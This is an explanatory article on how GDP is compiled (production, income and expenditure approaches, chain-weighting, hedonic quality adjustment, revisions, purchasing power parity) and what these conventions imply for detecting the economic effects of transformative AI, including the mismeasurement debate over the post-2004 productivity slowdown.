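# What GDP can and cannot show about the economic effects of transformative AI

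## What GDP counts and how it is compiled

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. A product is final if its buyer consumes it, invests in it or takes it abroad, rather than using it up to make something else. Statisticians calculate GDP as part of the national accounts, which are official statistics that follow internationally agreed rules. They include some output that nobody sells, which they value by convention. Most headlines about economic growth refer to real GDP, which is GDP corrected for price changes.

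Economists who study advanced AI use GDP to predict the technology's effects on an economy and to check whether those effects have appeared yet. To predict effects, for example, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume that extremely capable AI exists and work out what follows for their own fields (*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*). As for checking, Coyle and Poquiz expect signs of a transformation to be hard to see in current statistics (*Making AI Count*, 2025). Both uses depend on what statisticians include in GDP.

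The AI in question usually goes by the name transformative AI: AI that changes the economy and society on a scale comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term to guide its funding. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set the bar at a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added three more concrete tests, any one of which would be enough:

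- AI could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition.

Only the test about jobs and wages uses economic units. It concerns what AI could do at a given cost, so it could be met before AI had added anything to output. A world could therefore meet Karnofsky's definition before GDP had changed much.

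People often take "transformative AI" to mean something smaller than intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser blamed this on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, he plotted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change after the original Industrial Revolution is much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noted that consultants already called AI transformative because of much smaller effects, and they found the comparison with the Industrial Revolution unclear.

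Much of the economic argument concerns cognitive work, which consists mainly of handling information, such as drafting contracts, writing software or keeping accounts. The national accounts do not report it as a separate category. Estimates differ in what they count as cognitive work because jobs such as nursing and site management combine it with other kinds of work.

### Kuznets, the Depression and the war

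Before the 1930s the US government had only fragmentary and sometimes conflicting figures on the economy, which hampered its response to the Great Depression. The Commerce Department commissioned the economist Simon Kuznets to estimate national income, and the Senate received the first results in 1934. Monthly income figures followed in 1938. They showed that incomes had dropped 11 per cent between August 1937 and March 1938, a fall that annual figures could not have tracked. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which now compiles American GDP, recounts this history in *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021).

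During the Second World War, US planners needed to know what the country could produce and what it would have to give up to mobilise. A total of incomes could not show this, so in 1942 the government introduced estimates of spending by category. These grew into gross national product (GNP), the forerunner of GDP. By 1947 the United States had a complete double-entry system of accounts. In the same year, the British economist Richard Stone wrote the report on which the international rules, the System of National Accounts (SNA), are still based.

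Governments managing a slump or mobilising for war needed a prompt and consistent count of production, mostly production for the market. They did not need a measure of well-being or of the pace of invention.

### One small economy, three calculations

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up production, income or spending. A simplified economy with no government or taxes shows why the three totals match.

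An importer buys chips abroad for 40 and sells them to an AI firm for 50. The AI firm sells services to a law firm for 60 and subscriptions to households for 30. It also pays its developers 20 in wages for the part of the year they spend writing software that the firm itself will use for several years. The law firm sells advice to households for 200.

| | Chip importer | AI firm | Law firm | Total |
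|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, plus software made for own use | 50 | 110 | 200 | 360 |
| Goods and services bought in and used up or resold | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| **Value added** | **10** | **110** | **140** | **260** |
| of which wages | 6 | 50 | 100 | 156 |
| of which profit before depreciation | 4 | 60 | 40 | 104 |

The production approach sums each producer's value added, which is the value of its output minus the value of the goods and services it bought and used up to make it. The total is 260. The AI firm's chips are not subtracted, because the firm will use them for more than a year, and BEA treats produced goods used for that long as fixed assets.

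The income approach adds up what people and firms earn from the same production. Wages of 156 and profits of 104 make 260. (A real economy also has taxes on production, which statisticians add, and subsidies, which they subtract.)

The expenditure approach adds up final purchases. Households spend 230, and investment is 70, made up of 50 for the chips and 20 for the home-made software. Statisticians then subtract imports of 40 from the total of 300, which again leaves 260.

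Adding up the sales column instead would give 360. Of the extra 100, 40 is foreign chips and 60 is AI services counted twice, once as the AI firm's sales and again in the price of legal advice. The gap is also large in real economies. For 2012, BEA put the gross output of all US industries at $29.2 trillion and GDP at $16.3 trillion.

Purchases between firms cancel out in GDP, so the revenue that AI companies earn from other businesses does not in itself add to it. Suppose the law firm cancels its AI contract and hires paralegals for 60 to do the same work. Its value added rises to 200, the AI firm's falls to 50, and GDP is still 260, but wages rise from 156 to 216. AI raises GDP in this example only if the law firm sells more advice or the paralegals it would otherwise hire produce something elsewhere.

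Statisticians subtract imports to remove the foreign production they have already recorded as investment. The subtraction does not mean, as is often thought, that buying from abroad lowers output. If the AI firm bought twice as many chips on the same terms, investment would rise by 50, imports by 40 and GDP by 10, which is the importer's margin. A boom in data centres can therefore add much more to spending than to domestic production if the chips come from abroad.

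Measured GDP also depends heavily on whether statisticians count spending on software and research as investment or as a running cost. If they treated the developers' 20 as a running cost, the AI firm's output would be 90 and GDP would be 240. BEA treated software that way until 1999, and research and development until 2013. It now counts both as investment, on the grounds that somebody owns them, they last, and firms use them repeatedly in production. If the law firm had spent its 60 on a software licence lasting several years instead of a yearly service, the payment would have counted as investment and GDP would have been 320.

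GDP is "gross" because it makes no deduction for assets that wear out. If the chips last five years and lose value evenly, 10 of the year's profits only covers their wear, and net domestic product is 250 (ignoring wear on the software). GDP is "domestic" because it counts production within the country, whoever owns the producer. If foreign shareholders received the AI firm's entire profit of 60, GDP would still be 260, but GNP, which counts output from labour and capital supplied by residents, would be 200.

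### What lies outside the boundary

The production boundary separates the activities that statisticians include in GDP from those they leave out. Unpaid housework, care for family members and do-it-yourself repairs fall outside it. BEA says it excludes such work because it has little effect on the rest of the economy and because including it would make the accounts less useful for analysing business cycles, a concern that dates from the 1930s. The 2008 international rules, reproduced in CISStat's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, do include some output that is never sold, such as the goods that people make for themselves and the housing that owner-occupiers in effect provide to themselves. They also include the work of paid domestic staff, so paying a housekeeper to do cleaning that you used to do yourself raises GDP.

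Under those rules, software and other "knowledge-capturing products" count when a business makes them for its own use but, by convention, not when a household does. If an engineering company's staff use an AI system to write an in-house program, the program counts as investment. GDP includes only the subscription payment when a family uses the same system to write a program for its own accounts.

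GDP also excludes most services that companies give away, because they have no price, even if users would have been willing to pay for them. BEA does estimate a value for some exceptions, such as banking services that customers receive without charge. Its largest such estimate is for owner-occupied housing. Leisure does not count as production, so GDP would not rise if AI let everyone produce the same output in a four-day week. GDP also excludes capital gains, such as a rise in an AI company's share price, because they change the value of existing assets without adding to production.

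Agrawal and colleagues, summarising Coyle and Poquiz, write that GDP metrics designed for an industrial economy systematically miss AI's effects, including free digital goods and quality improvements in personalised services. GDP excludes free goods by design, so better statistics of the existing kind would not capture them. Quality improvements in paid services should count towards GDP, but whether they do depends on how well statisticians correct for prices.

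GDP includes government output, but courts, police forces and state schools mostly do not sell what they produce, so statisticians value it by what it costs to produce. For example, a court registry's only cost might be the 50 it pays its clerks. If it then spends 10 on an AI service, cuts its wage bill to 25 and handles the same number of cases, the value of its output in money terms falls from 50 to 35. GDP falls by 15 until the clerks find other work. Private firms can also cut costs with AI, but their customers' payments provide an independent check on what the output is worth. The registry has no such check, so its gain in efficiency is recorded as a fall in output.

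### Surveys, tax records and revisions

BEA estimates these transactions mostly from data that other agencies collect for their own purposes, because no office observes them directly. The Census Bureau surveys manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers every month and services every quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics supplies employment and price data. BEA also uses records the government already holds from tax returns, payroll systems and customs documents. Every five years, an economic census covers business establishments in much greater detail. BEA uses it to build benchmark input-output tables, which show what each industry sells to every other industry and to final buyers, and then adjusts the rest of the accounts to match.

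The data that arrive soonest are also the least complete. Firms can usually decline to answer the monthly and quarterly surveys, whereas the annual surveys and the census are generally compulsory. Where data have not yet arrived, BEA extends past trends or uses judgement. Early estimates are weak on services, which matters for detecting AI's effects. BEA publishes its first GDP estimate about 30 days after a quarter ends, but it receives early results from the services survey only after about 50 days. Those results feed into the estimates of software investment and several consumer services.

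Further estimates follow at about 60 and 90 days. An annual update each September adds data from fuller surveys and tax records. Roughly every five years, a comprehensive update adds the economic census and any changes of definition, and it can alter figures going back many years.

Between the 30-day and 90-day estimates of a quarter, real GDP growth changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, up or down, over the years 2000–2024 (BEA 2026). *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf 2024) compares the early estimates for 1999–2022 with the latest available ones, most of which had been through at least one comprehensive update. The average difference from the first estimate was larger, at 1.21 points, for quarterly real growth at an annual rate. A quarter first reported at 2 per cent growth could easily be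 revised to 1 or 3 per cent.

Estimates of annual growth are revised less, because errors in one quarter often offset errors in another. Fixler and colleagues found an average revision of between 0.37 and 0.71 percentage points, depending on which annual estimate they started from. Early estimates of investment are much less accurate. For equipment and intellectual property products, which include chips, software and research, the first quarterly estimate of real growth was off by 4.72 points on average.

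In the toy economy, the spending and income totals match because the example is set up that way. In practice, BEA estimates them from different sources and calls the difference between them the statistical discrepancy. BEA considers the spending data more reliable, and the income total does undergo larger revisions. BEA also publishes an average of the two totals.

Fixler and colleagues explain that nobody observes the true value of GDP, so BEA can only measure how closely its successive estimates agree, which is not a margin of error in the usual sense. The estimates agree fairly well. The first estimate of growth in money terms had the same sign as the latest one 97 per cent of the time, and upward and downward revisions to real growth nearly cancelled out. BEA also reports that the early revisions have more than halved since 2010–2014. A lasting change in growth of a percentage point or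 more should therefore still be visible after revisions. But an AI effect of three-tenths of a point in a single year is smaller than the average revision, so anyone who claims to have found one needs evidence other than GDP.

### Labour share, productivity and the residual

Three further quantities appear in almost every estimate of what AI might do to growth, and all of them build on the accounts.

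The labour share is the part of GDP that goes to workers. In the toy economy, wages are 156 out of 260, or 60 per cent. But the owners of a law firm are often partners who also practise law, so part of the firm's profit in the table is pay for their work. If half of the firm's profit of 40 is pay for work, the labour share is 176 out of 260, or 68 per cent. Official statisticians have the same problem with everyone who is self-employed, so they estimate how much of that income is pay for work.

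The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines labour productivity as GDP per hour of labour. Labour productivity can rise because people work with more or better equipment, which economists call capital deepening, or because the same labour and capital produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to isolate the second effect. It is the output growth not explained by growth in labour and capital, and RAND, a US research institute, describes it as the usual proxy for technological progress.

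Growth accounting is the calculation that separates them:

$$g_Y = s_K\, g_K + s_L\, g_L + g_{TFP}$$

Here $g_Y$ is the growth of real GDP, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth of capital and of hours worked, and $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of income that go to capital and labour, which add up to 1. The shares can serve as weights only on the assumption that markets pay labour and capital roughly what an extra unit of each adds to output. With a labour share of 60 per cent, output growth of 3 per cent, capital growth of 4 per cent and growth in hours of 1 per cent:

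$$g_{TFP} = 3 - (0.4 \times 4) - (0.6 \times 1) = 0.8 \text{ per cent}$$

Labour productivity in this example grows by 2 per cent a year, with 1.2 points coming from capital deepening and 0.8 from TFP. A rush to build data centres would first raise the contribution from capital deepening. It would raise TFP only if output then grew by more than the additional capital accounts for.

Because TFP growth is calculated as a residual, it absorbs every error made elsewhere in the calculation. Using the labour share of 68 per cent, which differs only in how it treats the law partners, gives TFP growth of about 1.0 per cent instead of 0.8. An error in output growth changes TFP growth by the same amount. If a later update lowered output growth from 3 per cent to 2.6, a fairly ordinary revision for annual data, measured TFP growth would fall by half, from 0.8 per cent to 0.4.

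Some economists nevertheless define transformative AI by TFP growth. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets the threshold at at least three to five times historical averages, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If 0.8 per cent were the average, the threshold would be 2.4 to 4 per cent, and with capital and hours growing as before, GDP would grow by 4.6 to 6.2 per cent a year. A few years of such growth would be hard to mistake for revisions, but this definition makes the arrival of transformative AI depend on what statisticians record. Measured TFP growth will not pick up AI output that is free, or that replaces clerks in an office whose output statisticians value at cost. A technology able to do half the world's paid work could therefore meet Karnofsky's definition without meeting this one.

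## From money values to real growth

Growth accounting starts from the growth of real GDP, which nobody can observe directly. Statisticians can in principle add up what everyone spent in a year, but they cannot add apples to oranges to get a quantity of fruit, as Landefeld and Parker's *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts* explained when BEA announced its present method in 1995. They have to value both at some set of prices. The choice of prices makes little difference while all prices rise together, but a very large difference when one price collapses, as the price of computing has and the price of cognitive work might.

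For a single product, statisticians correct for price changes by dividing spending by a price index, called a deflator. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), buyers spend $14 on a product in a year when its deflator is 112, compared with 100 in the reference year, so its real value is $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50. BEA has physical counts for some products, but most of its data are in dollars, so it calculates most quantities this way. If the deflator is 1 per cent too high, real output comes out about 1 per cent too low.

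Combining several products is harder. Suppose an economy produces only computing and haircuts, and the price of computing falls by 90 per cent:

| | Year 1 quantity | Year 1 price | Year 2 quantity | Year 2 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10 | $10 | 100 | $1 |
| Haircuts | 90 | $10 | 90 | $10 |

Spending is $1,000 in both years, so nominal GDP has not grown. But in the second year people have ten times as much computing and the same number of haircuts.

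A Laspeyres quantity index values both years' output at the old prices:

$$Q_L = \frac{\sum p_1 q_2}{\sum p_1 q_1} = \frac{(10 \times 100) + (10 \times 90)}{(10 \times 10) + (10 \times 90)} = \frac{1900}{1000} = 1.90$$

A Paasche index values both years' output at the new prices:

$$Q_P = \frac{\sum p_2 q_2}{\sum p_2 q_1} = \frac{(1 \times 100) + (10 \times 90)}{(1 \times 10) + (10 \times 90)} = \frac{1000}{910} \approx 1.10$$

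A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two:

$$Q_F = \sqrt{Q_L \times Q_P} \approx 1.44$$

Real GDP has therefore grown by 90 per cent at old prices, about 10 per cent at new prices, or about 44 per cent by the Fisher index. The 90 extra units of computing are worth $900 at the old price, as much as all the haircuts, but only $90 at the new one. Swapping prices and quantities in the formulas gives the matching price indexes. The Fisher price index is about 0.69, a fall of 31 per cent. Multiplying it by the Fisher quantity index gives 1, as it should, because total spending has not changed.

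Landefeld and Parker say that each year's prices are equally valid and that economic theory favours a compromise, the geometric mean of the two results, which is called the Fisher index. According to the Brookings Institution (2018), this index closely approximates a cost-of-living index, which tracks the income people need to stay equally well off as prices change. In a BEA example, the price of oranges doubles and the price of apples rises by a quarter. Fruit output grows by 20 per cent at the old prices, 6 per cent at the new prices and 13 per cent by the Fisher index. The results are closer together when price changes are less extreme.

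### Chain-weighting

Until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Once computers had become cheap, measured growth depended heavily on which year was chosen. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that US real GDP grew in 1998 by 4.5 per cent at 1995 prices, 6.5 per cent at 1990 prices, 18.8 per cent at 1980 prices and 37.4 per cent at 1970 prices. The computing power sold in 1998 would have been extremely expensive in 1970, so at 1970 prices its growth dominated GDP growth.

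Buyers tend to switch to whatever has become relatively cheaper, so output usually grows fastest where prices have fallen. Valuing output at old prices gives those products too much weight, and valuing it at much later prices gives them too little. For example, the San Francisco Fed (2002) reports that US manufacturing grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1977 and 1987 when measured at 1987 prices, but by 2.7 per cent with chain-weighting.

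BEA used to limit the problem by moving the base year forward about every five years, which also changed the growth rates of earlier years. In *Chain-weighting*, a December 1995 New York Fed guide, Steindel reported that the move from 1982 to 1987 prices had cut average growth for 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points. Computers made such revisions harder to ignore, because between 1985 and 1995 the price of computers and other office machines fell by 11 per cent a year while real business spending on them rose by 21 per cent a year.

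To produce a chain-weighted index, BEA calculates a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together. Growth of 3 per cent followed by growth of 2 per cent gives 1.03 × 1.02 = 1.0506, or growth of 5.06 per cent over the two years. Steindel compares chain-weighting with the use of fixed prices in an economy that makes potato chips and computers. Every five years computer output doubles and the price of a computer halves, while chip output rises slowly. Over 15 years the economy grows by 253 per cent at the first year's prices, 53 per cent at the last year's prices and 108 per cent with a simplified form of chain-weighting.

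Some critics objected that the new method would hide a productivity boom driven by high technology. Steindel replied that updating the base year to 1992 would also have lowered recent growth, and that wanting higher figures was a poor reason to keep 1987 prices. He imagined a factory that could easily switch from making widgets to computers. If the two products now sell for the same price, the switch adds nothing to the value of output. But using 1987 prices, BEA would have recorded the switch as growth, because computers cost more than widgets that year.

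Because chain-weighting uses current prices, a product's effect on growth depends on its current share of spending. Whelan gives an approximate rule for year-to-year changes:

$$g_Y \approx \theta\, g_X + (1-\theta)\, g_Z$$

Here $g_Y$ is the growth of real GDP, $g_X$ is the growth of one product, $g_Z$ is the growth of everything else, and $\theta$ is the product's share of nominal spending, averaged over the two years. If computers account for half of spending and their output grows by 10 per cent a year while nothing else grows, real GDP grows by 5 per cent.

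In the haircut economy, computing accounts for a tenth of spending. Suppose its price falls by the same 90 per cent, but evenly over ten years, while spending on it stays constant. Chained real GDP then grows by about 2.3 per cent a year and ends up 26 per cent higher. The one-year calculation gave 44 per cent, so the total depends on the path of prices as well as their final level. If computing output rose a thousandfold in the same gradual way, real GDP would double. If computing accounted for only 1 per cent of spending, the same rise would add 7 per cent.

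A product's share of spending can also shrink as it gets cheaper. In Steindel's economy, spending on computers stays the same while spending on potato chips rises, so the computers' share falls from 33 to 18 per cent. Chained growth slows from 32.5 per cent in the first five years to 23.3 per cent in the last five, even though computer output doubles in both periods. An AI service that improved enormously but made up little of people's spending would add little to measured growth.

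Under chain-weighting, the real values of GDP's parts no longer add up to real GDP, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of one technology. Whelan warned against subtracting real computer output from real GDP to measure growth in the rest of the economy. For 1996–98, this method gives growth of only 2.1 per cent a year outside computing, compared with 3.8 per cent for GDP. The 2.1 per cent estimate is too low because the subtraction values computers at 1992 prices, which were far higher.

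The share rule avoids this mistake. Suppose real GDP grows by 3 per cent, and AI equipment made domestically accounts for 2 per cent of GDP, with output growing by 30 per cent. The equipment contributes 0.6 percentage points to GDP growth, and everything else grows by about 2.4 per cent.

### Adjusting for quality

The formulas assume that a unit of computing is the same in both years, but products change. Quality adjustment treats an improvement as more output at a lower price.

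The traditional approach is the matched-model method, in which price collectors follow exactly the same variety of a product from one period to the next. BEA considers it reliable for fairly standardised products and less accurate when features and prices change quickly. One difficulty arises when a model disappears. Suppose a $1,100 laptop replaces a $1,000 one with half the memory. If statisticians treat the two as the same product, they record a 10 per cent price rise and no extra output. If they instead link the new model to the old one so that the index shows no change at the switch, they in effect value the extra memory at $100 and count each new laptop as 1.1 old ones.

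Hedonic regression estimates the value of the extra memory from market prices. Statisticians collect the prices and features of many models and fit an equation such as:

$$\ln p_i = a + b \ln(\text{memory}_i) + c \ln(\text{speed}_i) + e_i$$

The coefficients $b$ and $c$ show how prices vary with each feature, and $e_i$ is the part of the price that the features do not explain. Suppose the results imply that doubling the memory raises the price by 25 per cent. The new laptop would then have sold for $1,250 in the old year. It actually sells for $1,100, so its quality-adjusted price has fallen by 12 per cent, and each new laptop counts as 1.25 old ones.

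Hedonic methods contributed to the switch to chain-weighting. When BEA adopted them for computers in the 1980s, they showed enormous price falls, which made growth measured at fixed prices much more sensitive to the choice of base year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses hedonic regression in many of its price indexes.

Quality adjustment has been uneven, however. Hausman (2003), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, complained that Windows 95 entered the consumer price index (CPI) with no adjustment for being better than the systems it replaced. Most buyers could have stayed with the older software, often at a lower price, so they evidently thought the new version was worth having. Hedonic regression also needs measurable features that buyers pay for, such as a computer's memory. The soundness of an AI system's legal advice is hard to measure.

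### Goods with no earlier price

Hausman argues that a better formula, such as Fisher's, fixes only the smaller problem of buyers switching between existing products. The larger errors come from new products, better versions of old ones and cheaper kinds of shop. A product launched this year had no price last year, so the Laspeyres quantity formula has no price at which to value it.

The theoretical solution, which Hausman takes from the economist John Hicks, is to use a "virtual price", at which demand for the product would have been zero. The launch then counts as a price cut from the virtual price to the actual one. Hausman's simplified version needs only the product's price $p$, the quantity sold $q$ and the price elasticity $\alpha$, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If demand follows a straight line, the virtual price is $p(1+\alpha)/\alpha$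 and the gain to buyers is:

$$\text{consumer surplus} = \frac{0.5\,p\,q}{\alpha}$$

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Suppose they spend $20 billion a year on a product and its demand curve is a straight line. If the elasticity is 0.5, the virtual price, at which nobody would buy the product, is three times the actual price and the surplus is $20 billion. If the elasticity is 2, the virtual price is one and a half times the actual price and the surplus is $5 billion. Hausman considers the straight line cautious because, for most new products, some buyers would probably pay much more than it implies. But the estimate depends heavily on the elasticity and on guesses about what people would do at prices they have never faced.

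Hausman's best-known case is the mobile phone, which the CPI did not cover until 15 years after its US launch. He estimated that American consumers gained more than $50 billion a year from it in 1994 and $111 billion in 1999, while they were spending about $24 billion a year on mobile service in 1996, according to *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward*, a summary from the US economic research organisation NBER.

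The official index of telecommunications prices rose by 1.02 per cent a year between 1988 and 1996. Hausman, in *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI*, calculated that it would have fallen by 1.28 per cent a year if it had included mobile phones. He later lowered his estimate of the error from 2.3 percentage points a year to between 0.8 and 1.9. If telecommunications made up 2 per cent of consumer spending, even an error of 2.3 points would have changed the growth of real consumption by only about 0.05 points a year.

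Over two centuries, errors of this size accumulate into very large ones. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, studied lighting because people have always wanted the same thing from it, even as the products changed. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he compared old light sources with modern ones by burning 9 kilograms of wood, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measuring the light with a meter.

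Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) gives Nordhaus's results in hours of work. A Babylonian would have had to work 41 hours to buy the light that a 75-watt bulb gives in an hour. An American colonist at the time of the Revolution would have needed about five hours, and an American in 1992 less than a second. He found that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since the beginning of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or a little under 4 per cent a year.

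Nordhaus suggested that real wages and output may have grown significantly faster since the Industrial Revolution than official figures show. But lighting is an extreme case. Haircuts have changed far less since 1800, and even a perfect price index for light would affect real GDP only in proportion to spending on lighting. Nordhaus's and Hausman's studies are good evidence that official indexes tend to overstate inflation and so understate growth, but they do not show by how much for the whole economy.

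### The productivity slowdown after 2004

If official figures miss so much of the gain from new products, they could in principle miss a whole boom. US labour productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year in 1995–2004 but by only 1.3 per cent a year in 2005–15 (Syverson, *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, 2016). Smartphones and social media spread during the slower years, so several economists, including Martin Feldstein and Joel Mokyr, suggested that much of the slowdown was an illusion (*The slowdown in manufacturing productivity growth*, 2017).

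Hulten and Nakamura (2019), in *Expanded GDP for Welfare Measurement in the 21st Century*, explain how digital technology can benefit people without raising GDP. In one of their examples, a free app steers drivers away from traffic jams. The drivers arrive sooner, but GDP falls because they buy less fuel. Hulten and Nakamura propose an "expanded GDP" that adds a money value for such benefits. Their estimates suggest that expanded GDP grew faster than real GDP over the previous three decades.

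Sceptics accept that the statistics miss such benefits, but they object that a constant error cannot explain a change in growth. Suppose the economy really grows by 3 per cent a year and statisticians record 2 per cent. If recorded growth later drops to 1 per cent and the error is still 1 point, real growth has dropped to 2 per cent, so the real slowdown is as large as the recorded one. For real growth to have stayed at 3 per cent, the error would have to have doubled to 2 points.

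Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found little evidence that errors had grown in this way. Official indexes already understated improvements in computer hardware before 2004. The errors later got worse for some equipment, but by then the United States was making less of it at home. The errors therefore lowered measured productivity growth more in 1995–2004 than afterwards, so correcting them makes the slowdown in labour productivity larger. The effect on TFP is smaller. Byrne and colleagues accept that smartphones and free online services bring consumers large benefits, but they regard most of these as gains in what people do with their own time, which GDP does not aim to measure.

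Syverson estimated that US GDP would have been at least $3 trillion higher, or $9,200 a person, if productivity growth had not slowed. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018), he put the gap at $4 trillion, or about $12,000 a person. Accounting for $3 trillion would take 27 innovations, each worth as much to consumers as Hausman's 1999 figure for mobile phones.

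Syverson then tested the mismeasurement explanation in four ways:

- Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much information technology each country produced or used.
- Published estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet fell far short of the missing output.
- For errors to explain even a modest part of the gap, the industries that make and service digital technology would have to have grown several times as fast as the official figures show.
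- Total income in the national accounts exceeded total spending after 2004, as it would if firms were paying workers to make things that they then gave away. But this pattern began before the slowdown, and it reflected unusually high profits rather than wages.

The comparison between countries is not conclusive by itself, because free services such as online search reached most rich countries at about the same time, whatever the size of their technology industries. But the four tests use different kinds of evidence and their results agree. Together with the work of Byrne and colleagues, they make it unlikely that mismeasurement explains much of the slowdown. Hulten and Nakamura could still be right that consumers gained more than GDP shows, since well-being can rise faster than production.

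The same test applies to the claim that AI is already transforming the economy without showing up in GDP. For the claim to hold, the measurement error must have grown since AI arrived. A list of benefits that GDP leaves out doesn't show this, because GDP also left out many of the benefits of search engines and mobile phones. If true growth had risen from 2 to 5 per cent a year while measured growth stayed at 2 per cent, the missing output after five years would equal about 16 per cent of measured GDP. A gap that large should show up in other data, such as incomes or estimates of consumer surplus.

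Some errors in AI prices would also barely affect GDP. If a country imports its AI chips and statisticians underestimate how much the chips have improved, they understate real investment and real imports by similar amounts, which largely offset each other in GDP. If a law firm buys an AI service whose price index is too high, statisticians understate the AI supplier's real value added and overstate the law firm's, but the total is unchanged. Errors in measuring what households buy or receive free are harder to dismiss because they have no such offset.

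These studies cover the years up to about 2015, so they cannot rule out a larger error now. The error could grow quickly if AI services improve faster than computers did and households use more of them. Economists would have to run the tests again on current data to find out whether it has grown.

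## Comparing countries and adding up world output

Comparing two countries in one year raises much the same problem as comparing two years in one country, because prices differ between places as well as over time. Economists also have to convert the countries' currencies. They can use the market exchange rate, at which banks and traders swap currencies, or purchasing power parity (PPP), the rate at which the same basket of goods costs the same in both countries. This choice changes total world output by tens of trillions of dollars and determines whether the United States or China has the larger economy.

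Suppose country A uses dollars, country B uses pesos, and a dollar buys 10 pesos. Both countries produce only haircuts and phones:

| | Price in A | Price in B | B's price at the market rate | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haircuts | $20 | 100 pesos | $10 | 500 | 200 |
| Phones | $500 | 5,000 pesos | $500 | 40 | 4 |

B produces 20,000 pesos' worth of haircuts and 20,000 pesos' worth of phones. The total, 40,000 pesos, is $4,000 at the market exchange rate. At A's prices, the same output is worth $6,000, because each haircut counts as $20 instead of $10.

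B's output costs 40,000 pesos in B and $6,000 in A, which implies a PPP of 6.67 pesos to the dollar. A's output costs $30,000 in A and would cost 250,000 pesos in B, which implies 8.33. The results differ because A spends more of its money on phones, which are no cheaper in B. Statisticians again use the Fisher formula to combine them:

$$\text{PPP} = \sqrt{\frac{40000}{6000} \times \frac{250000}{30000}} \approx 7.45 \text{ pesos per dollar}$$

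At that rate B's GDP is about $5,370, or 18 per cent of A's. At the market rate it is 13 per cent.

### Why services are cheaper in poor countries

The two conversions would agree if everything cost the same everywhere at the market rate. Phones do in this example, because traders would otherwise buy them where they were cheap and sell them where they were expensive. Haircuts can't be shipped, so their prices can differ between countries. Elekdag and Lall (2008) explain in *Global Growth Estimates Trimmed After PPP Revisions* that developing countries typically have low prices for goods and services that do not cross borders, so market rates understate their output.

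The usual explanation for these low prices is the Balassa–Samuelson effect, which Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson described independently in 1964. Suppose a factory worker in A makes twice as many phones an hour as one in B. Phones sell for the same price in both countries, so A's factories can pay twice the wage. A's barbers work no faster than B's, but barbershops in A must roughly match factory pay or lose their staff. A haircut therefore costs $20 in A, compared with $10 in B. This explanation depends on workers being able to change industries, and on rich countries having a much larger productivity lead in traded goods than in services.

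AI could widen or narrow this price gap. If it made only A's phone factories more productive, wages and haircut prices in A would rise further above B's. But if companies sold AI legal advice online at one world price, as they do phones, the price of legal advice would differ less between the two countries. A $20 subscription would cost as much as one haircut in A and two in B.

### How the International Comparison Program works

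Most PPPs come from the International Comparison Program (ICP), a project begun in 1968 and coordinated by the World Bank. Its tenth round covered 176 economies for 2021, according to the World Bank's *Global purchasing power parities data released for 2021* (2024). The ICP also imputed results for 19 economies that did not take part (United Nations, 2025). Results from the 2024 round are due in 2027, according to the timetable in the World Bank's *Global updates*.

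National statisticians price items from a list for their own region, such as Asia or Africa, and from a global list that every region shares. The World Bank's *PPP calculation and estimation* describes how these cover household consumption, government consumption and investment. The ICP then combines the prices in stages:

1. It calculates a PPP for each narrow category of spending, called a basic heading. Suppose one kind of rice costs 20 pesos in B and $4 in A, and another costs 40 pesos and $5. The ratios are 5 and 8, and their geometric mean is about 6.3 pesos to the dollar. Some regions instead use a regression that estimates each country's price level from all the items it has priced.
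2. It weights the categories by what each country spends on them and calculates a Fisher index for every pair of countries, as in the example of haircuts and phones.
3. It makes the pairs consistent. The direct comparison of A with B might give 7.45 pesos to the dollar, while a comparison through a third country gives 8. The ICP takes a geometric mean of the direct and indirect results. With three countries the direct result counts twice, which gives about 7.63.
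4. It links the regions through the prices of the global items. According to the World Bank, it keeps each country's share of its region's output as the region calculated it. Adding Brazil therefore does not change how China compares with India.

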